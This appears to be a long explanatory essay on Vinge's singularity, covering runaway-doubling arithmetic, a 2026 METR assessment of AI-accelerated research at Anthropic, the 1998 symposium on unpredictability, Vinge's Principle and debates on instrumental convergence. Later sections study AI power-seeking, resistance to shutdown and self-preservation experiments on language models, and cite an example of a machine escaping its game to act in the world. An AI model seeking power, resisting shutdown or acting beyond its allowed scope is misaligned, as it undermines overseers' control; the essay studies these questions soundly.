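The time elapsed after n doublings is 4 − 4/2ⁿ years, so the first doubling is complete at 2 years, the second at 3 and the third at 3.5. The total stays below 4 years however many doublings occur. At each doubling, the machines' speed relative to the start is 4 divided by the number of years left before the four-year limit. The toy version of Tipler's collapsing universe had the same kind of curve, with computers doing unlimited work in a finite time. Yudkowsky used the hardware figures of the day and got a date of 2021.

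The finite total depends on each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If each takes a fraction r of the time of the last, the total is 2/(1 − r) years. That makes 20 years when r is 0.9, and when r is 1, speed doubles every two years with no end date. Manufacturing pushes r towards 1. Suppose making the chips takes three months of every cycle, however fast the designers work. The first three cycles then last 24, 13.5 and 8.25 months. After four years, when the halving schedule would have reached infinite speed, the machines are eight times as fast as at the start. From then on the cycles settle towards three months each, which is ordinary exponential growth. Without a minimum cycle time, the fifty-first doubling would have to take about 56 billionths of a second.

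Yudkowsky later became more careful about this. In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considers what would happen if Intel's engineers had much faster computers on their desks, and guesses that chip speeds would double every seventeen months instead of eighteen. In 1996 he had imagined a somewhat different case, in which the engineers themselves ran on the faster chips, but the later example shows that computing speed need not be what limits chip design.

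Even if we accept the sum, with its infinity at the end of year four, it calculates only speed, and speed alone does not put a thought beyond a patient human. A quantity can also grow without limit and still be understood. A coin spun on a table rattles faster and faster as it settles, and in simple models the rate becomes infinite at a definite moment. Physicists understand this motion quite well, and the real coin stops moving at about that moment. Vinge (2005) said in a talk that a singularity in his sense need not involve anything becoming infinite. Conversely, a single jump in the quality of thought, with no growth afterward, might produce a mind that humans could not understand.

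The ban on discussing life after the singularity did not last long. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) offered "a series of educated guesses" about it. On his website, he now calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". His change of mind does not refute the argument, but it means the most extreme statement of the incomprehensibility claim no longer has its author's support.

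### Four years before the window closes

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract of *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another copy of the essay, predicts the technological means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023. At the end of 2026, four years remain in his 2005–2030 range, and there is now direct evidence on the feedback that he and Good described, in which machines speed up the making of better machines.

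The evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reading internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

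The figure is based mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

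This fits Vinge's premise that machine intelligence speeds up progress, but he expected the greater-than-human mind to come first and the acceleration to follow from it. The research has sped up even though Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, does not seem close to being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives some idea of the friction that the doubling calculation left out. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If AI is to double overall progress by improving methods alone, those improvements must come two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If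 the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows as the square root of labour, so finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to make the models improve twice as fast. In Yudkowsky's calculation, the same speedup would make the models improve ten times as fast.

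Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck is yet in sight ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, Good's loop). Both may turn out to be right. So far, though, METR has measured one shift from a slower rate to a faster one, which is consistent with either the early part of a runaway or a single lasting step up.

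Anthropic's safety policy includes a test for such a runaway. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the baseline pace, in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Outsiders therefore cannot check this forecast about the approach to Vinge's singularity.

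Even the present was hard to assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. In its filings, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact, and a week later added that this had already happened.

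Test scores lag behind the research that produces them, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. None of these difficulties arises because an AI is too intelligent to understand. Anthropic does foresee a problem closer to Vinge's worry. It warns that as Claude takes over more of the work, the company's own processes may become hard for "any individual or group of humans to understand and control". It plans to record the critical steps of AI development and have other AI systems search the records for signs of trouble. This will help the people in charge only if they can understand what those systems report.

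## Whether anything can be foreseen beyond such a point

Vinge softened his claim about the future in 1998, after mostly sympathetic readers questioned it. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. I. J. Good and Frank Tipler were among those who did not. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments under almost the same title.

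Most people who had argued with Vinge before doubted that a machine could ever equal a human. This group readily believed that one could, and Vinge noticed that they objected most often to his claim that a world with superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### What "unpredictable" adds

Nick Bostrom, in his comment in *Vinge's Singularity Concept*, found three separate claims in the word "singularity":

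- **Verticality:** at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates a superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the other two did. He pointed out how strong the third is. Everyone can agree that people know little about such a future, but the third claim is that nobody could know more.

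If nothing could be foreseen beyond the singularity, Bostrom argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could predict what any present action would lead to. This argument does not refute the claim, since people might really be in that position, but few of those who called the future unknowable accepted the consequence. In 1996, Yudkowsky held that discussing life after the singularity was futile and also that people should reach it as fast as possible, though if Bostrom is right, the first view left him no grounds for the second.

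Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* tries to show that the Singularity is both unpredictable and urgent. It argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have intentions we cannot now conceive, and therefore to bring profound change, though we don't know what that change will be. It compares the situation to a terrorist having wired up a nuclear bomb. But this gives people a reason to act beforehand only because they do know that the change will be large and that humans will probably have lost control. Someone who knew only that could decide whether to let the Singularity happen, but could not choose between ways of doing so.

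Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, made a different list of three, which the writer Damien Broderick reported in his comment. In a "transcension", people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable by augmenting their minds or copying them into computers. At an "inflexion point", progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. A "prediction horizon" is a date after which people cannot predict or understand much because the world has become too strange.

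Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, models the singularity as an inflexion point with the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is what people know, K is everything there is to know and r sets the pace. Knowledge grows fastest when X reaches half of K, and more and more slowly after that, so the world after this kind of singularity should be easier to forecast than the world before it. Sandberg also describes the prediction horizon more cautiously than Vinge did, as a point beyond which the future is impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience", which leaves open that people might learn more.

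Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas. He complained that many discussions of it stop when someone says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson agreed, calling the word "unknowable" a mental block that kept many smart people from thinking past a certain point. He said that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

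Vinge had described an opaque wall across the future. Hanson proposed a fog instead, in which sight fails gradually and a better lamp helps. He had used the image that July in a post called *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998). He wrote that it is very hard to work out how all the minds we can imagine would interact, but that this is the usual difficulty of forecasting and no reason to stop trying. He accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. Which image is better depends on whether anything can shed light on what lies beyond such a point, and the symposium produced four proposals for what might.

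### Limits that bind any mind

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, began his comment by defining prediction as giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone following the campaign could reasonably think it very likely. By this definition, ruling out even one possible future is a prediction about the others.

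Physics rules out quite a few conceivable technologies. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so very probably no machine, however intelligent, will ever signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without new physics, and without knowing what the technology will be.

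Sandberg gives a limit on growth which means that no mind, however clever, could keep doubling its supply of matter every year. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach within time t of starting to expand is at most V = 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. The relative growth rate of this volume is V′/V = 3/t. After a thousand years, the reachable volume is growing by at most 0.3 per cent a year, and after a million years by at most 0.0003 per cent.

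Nielsen's other examples came from the theory of computation. In one, Succinct Circuit Value, a short description specifies an enormous logic circuit, and the task is to say whether the circuit outputs 0 or 1. A description that labels each gate with a 300-digit binary number can specify about 2 × 10⁹⁰ gates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Theorists have proved that no conventional algorithm can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the descriptions get longer. Nielsen said they had proved the same for quantum computers. That had not been proved at the time, though few experts would have doubted it was true.

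These results are the most secure of any offered in the symposium, but they rule out very little. The theorem about circuits concerns the hardest cases, and a superintelligence might never need to solve one. Sandberg cites a bound on information storage by which a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can hold at most about 10⁴³ bits. A terabyte disk holds roughly 10¹³, so storage could improve by about thirty orders of magnitude before reaching the bound. Relativity has no bearing on what people who worry about superintelligence mostly want to know, which is whether they will be alive and free afterwards.

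Bostrom's definition of unpredictability made an exception for what follows from physics, so Nielsen's examples count against Vinge's phrase "completely unknowable" but not against Bostrom's more careful version. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people could attain any goal that a human could state and whose success someone could measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

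### Competition and cost

Hanson hoped to learn more from selection. His July post describes a "zoo of possible minds" that humans can already imagine using computer science, psychology and the study of animals. An analyst could work out when each type would become possible, who would want to build it, and which types would win in competition, without needing to follow the winners' thoughts. Finney (1998) observed on the list that even an insect models people well enough to keep out of their way.

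For example, suppose that two populations of artificial minds start with equal wealth, and that one's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and the other's by 9. After a thousand years the first population is about 9,000 times richer. An economist could predict with some confidence that it would own nearly everything, without knowing how it did so. After ten years, however, it would be only about 10 per cent richer, so this kind of forecast is better suited to the distant future than to the first decade, which people alive at the time would most want to know about.

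The forecast also assumes that there are competitors. Bostrom thought economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of many independent agents, but suspected there might not be many such agents. A single superintelligence with no rivals could be as wasteful as it liked. Several superintelligences might also agree to stop competing. Nielsen was unsure anyone could say much about future political and economic institutions, given how badly people had forecast the ones they lived under.

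In the same collection, the philosopher Max More used economics to predict a slower transition. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", unless advanced robots and molecular manufacturing came first. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. If Vinge is right, human institutions would restrain such minds only briefly.

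Bostrom made one bold forecast, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Only the speed limit comes from physics. The rest depends on the superintelligence wanting more matter and energy, which would be useful for almost any goal. Astronomers have not seen such a sphere coming from anywhere else, which suggests, if the forecast is right, that superintelligences are very rare or very far away. Vinge had suggested that alien civilisations seem silent because they are too strange for us to interact with, and Bostrom disagreed. In his replies, Vinge conceded that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity does.

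### The builders' values

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal is to predict the world's direction from what superintelligences value. He argues that people will build the first superintelligences, or turn into them, and should therefore be able to influence their values. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was heading. Each value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of the thing valued. For example, a superintelligence that values pleasure would gradually arrange all the matter within its reach to produce pleasure.

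Bostrom argued that the only plausible values are the few that many of the most influential people will hold when the first superintelligence appears. The future would then contain a small number of "tracks", and once on one of them, events would follow it to the end. Under this "track hypothesis", foreseeing the future depends on knowing what certain people want rather than on understanding a mind that nobody can follow.

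This argument depends on the system ending up with its builders' values. Bostrom knew that it might not, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. He wrote that a superintelligence could devote itself to making as many park benches as possible, but that it is hard to imagine why anybody would build one that did. However, builders can get such a result without wanting it. A company that wants satisfied customers, for example, may train a system on customer ratings and end up with one that values ratings. There are endlessly many such stand-ins, and nobody need hold any of them as a value, so if such mistakes are common, the list of tracks is no longer short. Bostrom came to take the danger more seriously. According to Goertzel (2015), Bostrom argued in his later book on superintelligence that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence.

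Some builders may not want to pass on their values. Yudkowsky told the list that he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years if he had enough computing power and a Manhattan Project to help him. In the symposium, he argued against giving an AI arbitrary goals and wanted it to work out for itself what was good. A forecaster who knew everything about his intentions would still not have known what goals his machine would pursue. And if several groups build superintelligences with different values, the result may be a compromise or a war, and none of their attractors describes either outcome.

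Bostrom also assumed that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and wrote that people who expect it to rebel in favour of some worthier purpose are at most describing human psychology. Goertzel contrasts this with the work of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who see intelligence as open-ended self-organisation, in which a system and its surroundings keep reshaping each other. Neither view has been tested on a superintelligence, but if Weinbaum and Veitas are right, the world may never settle into a fixed state.

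Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew which course the future would take might be unable to calculate what its end would look like or imagine how it would feel to live there. Nagel raised the second difficulty about imagining what it is like to be a bat, and Bostrom thought it left plenty of room for useful predictions. His hypothesis is best read as a conditional forecast that the more reliably people can give a machine the values they intend, the more of the future they can foresee. On this view, people partly determine where the prediction horizon lies, which is a reason to work on the problem rather than wait.

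### Scenarios

Vinge preferred scenarios to forecasts. He wrote that he did not know what the future held, but that playing with plausible stories was fun and could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, suggested doing this systematically by listing the assumptions that separate one scenario from another, treating each as a question, and making a table with an axis for every question. Each cell is a possible future, and an empty cell is one that nobody has thought about. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. Vinge liked the idea but pointed out that scenario planners often do better with three or four stories and a few wild cards.

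On 15 September 1998 he ranked his own scenarios in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. He thought a very sudden takeoff from a network of many small processors was most likely. His second scenario was that no singularity would occur, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. The enhancement of human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into a kind of superorganism.

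He described the second of these futures with a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in software. Vinge also proposed a way to tell which future was coming. He would bet on the second if programmers were still designing large systems as deterministic machines, and on the singularity if they had turned to non-deterministic, biological methods and if in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described in biological terms.

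Vinge's scenarios have had some success, since the leading AI systems are now neural networks that developers train on data instead of programming line by line. But that success concerns the development of AI before superintelligence, and it does not show that scenarios can describe what comes after. A table of scenarios covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so it cannot include a development that depends on an idea no human has had. Scenarios are also less informative than a forecast, because a large enough collection of them will contain something like the truth whatever happens. Vinge said that his were not consistent with one another.

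### What Vinge gave up

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge considered the argument that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He wrote that he did not have "any killer argument to counter this", only an intuition. That intuition still led him to support the strong version of the unknowability claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found "a more level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible. He suggested that a superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but that vastly better unconscious faculties would feed it what we would call intuition.

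He was ready to defend a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. This is close to Bostrom's point about steering.

If Vinge is right about even the milder claim, the way people adapted to steam or electricity is a poor guide to how they would adapt to a superintelligence. Even when a past invention baffled most people, somebody understood it, and a patient student could usually learn from that person. We could not count on that with a superintelligence. Michael Lorrey had suggested on the list that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. In a post of 19 September, Vinge agreed that someone who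 became superhuman might see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" made him think of earlier technological changes, which the flexible human mind had been able to absorb. He expected a difference more like that between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that someone who became superhuman would still be the same person. A child develops from an embryo, he wrote, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has merely moved its horizon.

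People can still forecast from physics, competition or the builders' values. The claim that progress would become less understandable leaves open how much less, and to whom, so it is easy to accept and hard to test. Hanson found it hard to object to and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants' world might be very difficult for us to envision after another billion years of technology. Vinge was suggesting that this much change would probably take a few years, and Hanson wanted to see the argument for it. When Vinge answered that the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted", Hanson gave up. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

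Vinge soon dropped the milder wording. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge described futures without a singularity. He began the talk by saying that he still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome and that what lay beyond it was unknowable.

### The religious pattern

Several commentators thought that the singularity sounded like religion. The novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hoping for a higher state of being, which people once sought through prayer and mental discipline and, more recently, through Marxism, eugenics and nuclear power. Max More wrote that it combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Some of the wording is similar too. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expects the rules people live by to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and St Paul says that the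 dead will rise in the twinkling of an eye.

Later critics sometimes treated the resemblance as a refutation. In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky complained of people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity and concluded that it was "geek religion". He called this a fourth meaning of the word, "Apocalyptism", and said these readers had learned none of the three actual theses.

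Where an idea comes from does not determine whether it is true. Alchemists had partly mystical reasons for wanting to turn one element into another, and physicists have since done it. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he said that a thinker who denies having a bias is at least deceiving himself. He told Yudkowsky that many successful ideologies had promised something both good and inevitable, but that such claims are sometimes true, and people have to watch what actually happens.

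The resemblance does weaken one kind of evidence. If people would find an idea attractive even if it were false, the number and fervour of its believers are weak evidence for it, and anyone assessing it has to rely on the arguments. Sandberg's complaint concerns what people do with the idea rather than where they got it. Even if the singularity is real, a person who stops asking questions because nobody can predict the future after it will learn no more about that future than one who stops because God's will is hidden.

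## Why a stronger agent's moves cannot be predicted although its success can

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument that human-level minds could never understand higher ones. A short proof supports a narrower claim, that they cannot predict everything a higher mind will do. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff named this idea after Vinge in 2013. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference work Arbital, limits it to domains "complicated enough that perfect play is not possible", where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

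### The proof

For chess, the argument runs as follows:

1. An engine is stronger than a certain player, meaning that it scores better against the same opponents under the same conditions.
2. Suppose the player could predict, in every position and within the time allowed, exactly which move the engine would make.
3. She could then make that move herself.
4. Anyone who makes the engine's moves in every position will score as well as the engine.
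5. She would therefore be as strong as the engine, which contradicts the first premise. So she cannot predict all its moves.

Yampolskiy applies the same reasoning to every kind of decision. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. This argument also requires that the person have the same means of acting. Anyone can move a chess piece, but a person who correctly predicts that a machine will run a million experiments at once cannot run them all.

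Both versions prove only that the observer will get some moves wrong, not how many. Many chess moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Suppose a club player correctly guesses 90% of a grandmaster's moves. If her successes are independent, she will guess every move of a forty-move game about once in seventy games, since 0.9⁴⁰ is about 0.015. She will miss four moves in an average game, and those four may be why the grandmaster wins.

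An observer can be as strong as an agent, or stronger, and still fail to predict its moves. Two equally strong grandmasters often surprise each other, and a grandmaster cannot predict a beginner's blunders. So Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb, that an agent will surprise an observer in proportion to the gap between their intelligences, can't be quite right.

### Four ways around it

Two players can fill the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 different orders, and a person who knows the basic strategy never loses, so even a perfect machine can only draw against them. The person may not know which corner the machine will take, but only because several moves are equally good. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an exception, in which the machine turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The machine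 would then be acting in the real world, where nobody knows the perfect strategy.

The principle can also fail if the weaker player has more time. Given a week for each move, that player may well find what a grandmaster found in three minutes, so the proof works only if both have the same time. Time is the only obstacle to predicting Vinge's "weak superhumanity". If it thinks a million times faster than a human, a person would need about 114 years to retrace one hour of its thinking, and the prediction would come far too late to be useful.

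A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue by carrying out its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a minute would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The reader concluded that Deep Blue was only faster than people, not better, and that the principle applies to it only under a time limit.

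A second computer could do the same work in three minutes, but the person using it would then play as well as Deep Blue. The principle therefore does not rule out predicting an agent by running a copy of it, which is roughly what engineers do when they test a system before release. This works only if the copy gets the same inputs as the original will, which is easy to arrange in chess but hard in almost any other setting.

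Finally, a strong agent may have known habits. Bobby Fischer opened with his king's pawn in nearly every game he played as White, so opponents who could not match him could still predict his first move. A self-driving car much safer than any human driver might be even more predictable. It would stop at every red light, and its superiority might show only in an occasional emergency. A strong agent has a reason to drop habits that its opponents can exploit, but not harmless ones. The proof concerns predicting every move, so habits do not contradict it, but they show that a greater intelligence could be predictable most of the time.

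The principle still holds for an observer who has no more time than the agent and cannot run a copy of it. The domain must also be what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls "rich", meaning that more computing power keeps producing better solutions than the best found so far. A perfect combination lock is complicated but not rich, because a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. A superintelligence limited to guessing might do no better than a human. Science, business and war are presumably rich, and people would badly want to predict what a superintelligence would do in them.

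### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

The player who cannot predict the engine's moves can still predict that it will beat her. This combination is Vingean uncertainty, and Elo ratings put numbers on it. If the engine's rating is d points above hers, the share of the points it can expect to take from her, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When two players' Elo ratings differ by 400 points, the stronger player's expected score per game, E, is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect to score about nine points in the first case and one in the second. The formula uses only the two ratings, which have no upper limit.

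The player can be unsure of each move the engine will make and still be sure that it will win. Suppose the engine faces ten critical positions in a game, and in each the player sees three plausible moves, of which one is sound and two lose. She cannot tell which is which, so she gives each a probability of one third, but she expects the engine to find the sound move every time. Now replace the engine with a machine that picks one of the three at random. Her forecast for each move is the same, but the machine will find all ten sound moves only once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, games. When she sees a move she had thought was bad, she should suspect that she misjudged it if the engine made it, but she can expect to win if the random machine did.

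The player knows the rules but cannot work out all their consequences. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this logical uncertainty. They compare it to knowing exactly which contraption of ramps and levers is inside a box without knowing which of two chutes a ball will come out of. A perfect reasoner would never have this uncertainty, because it could deduce from the rules which move was sound.

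Deep Blue is the usual example of Vingean uncertainty, but it illustrates only the unpredictability of moves well, because its engineers had little reason to be confident that it would win. It won its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½, which corresponds to an Elo gap of less than 60 points, and an earlier version had lost to him the year before. An observer can be sure of the result only if one player is much stronger, although even a slight superiority makes some moves unpredictable.

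To predict the outcome, an observer must also know the agent's goal, and the rules must stay fixed. In chess, the rules define a win and the legal moves, and the programmers built the engine to win. An equally skilled engine built to lose would lose nearly every game. Suppose an observer thinks that an agent has one of ten goals, all equally likely, and that each would lead to a different outcome. Even if the agent's success rate rises from 91 to 99 per cent, she can still give each outcome a probability of only about a tenth, because nearly all her uncertainty is about which goal the agent has.

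### Forecasting without the goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. The first, an idea Bostrom had put forward earlier, is to start from its builders' values. The second applies if it began as a digital copy of a human brain, because it might keep that person's motives. The third, which doesn't require knowing its final goal, is to work out which subgoals would help with almost any goal.

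The third idea, which Bostrom called "instrumental convergence", builds on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a goal as modest as making exactly 32 paperclips might use any amount of extra resources to keep checking its count, as long as this didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

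If Bostrom is right, observers who don't know a superintelligence's goal can still predict some of its behavior. He says they could predict that it would try to acquire resources, but not how, because it might use plans that no human would think of. Yampolskiy goes further and writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, but recent criticism makes that hard to accept.

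The first difficulty is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents also pursue things to different degrees. Most people want money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few try to take over the world. An argument that a superintelligence would disempower humanity has to show that it would go that far, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

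Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically, asking which choices a superintelligent agent would tend to make if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will decline the first.

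Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. The agent is biased towards roulette because it can lead to more choices, so this bias is not the same as wanting to survive. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent even to preserve its goals, which is the subgoal Gallow's analysis supports most.

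Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measuring an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If an agent could do everything from position A that it could do from position B, and more, then it can never do worse by choosing A, and for some possible goals it will do better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose A. This gives some support to the claim that agents would pursue survival as a subgoal, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which is all it could do if it were destroyed.

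Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot predict its choice in every case from any ranking of positions by power. The example in his proof works with any number of outcomes above two. With ten, the agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine, or triple the weight of one outcome, giving that outcome a chance of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

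| | Strike out one outcome | Triple the weight of one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with any outcome but one | 100% chance of satisfaction | 92% |
| Agent content with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the other wants the power to pursue the one outcome it hopes for. An observer who does not know which kind of agent it is cannot predict which option it will choose. Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a real chance at nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. It may be of little use in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and takes resources.

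The best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking has a different weakness. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that most ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world favour keeping more options open. Being shut down is a single state with no way out, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. Either designers have an easy way to keep their machines harmless, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

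Gallow and Tarsney both treat an agent's goals as random, but developers train their systems rather than choosing goals at random. Thorstad argues that a system able to learn human values, even imperfectly, is unlikely to end up with a random reshuffling of them. That is reasonable, but how well the training works depends on the particular system and can't be derived from the mathematics. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument that convergence would lead machines to resist shutdown needs substantial further assumptions, and that the experimental case needs much more evidence.

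Experiments on language models are hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested in 2025 that models that seemed to protect themselves may only have been following conflicting instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. But even a clear bias would not show that almost every goal leads to self-preservation. Language models learn from human writing, and humans generally want to live. A model might have inherited the tendency from them, much as Bostrom's digital copy would keep a person's motives.

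Convergent subgoals therefore make some forecasts more likely to be right, but they do not replace knowledge of the agent's goal. Such forecasts may be almost all that someone needs to decide how careful to be. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Moves that are not on the list

A chess player can at least list the engine's legal moves, typically about thirty. Outside games, an agent may have options that the observer has never imagined. Arbital calls this "cognitive uncontainability", because the observer's mind cannot contain all the agent's possibilities.

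An agent need not be more intelligent than the observer to find a solution the observer did not predict. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It kept whatever worked, without understanding radio, and the physical world offered more possibilities than the researchers had in mind. Soares and Fallenstein note that a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have led to the same solution.

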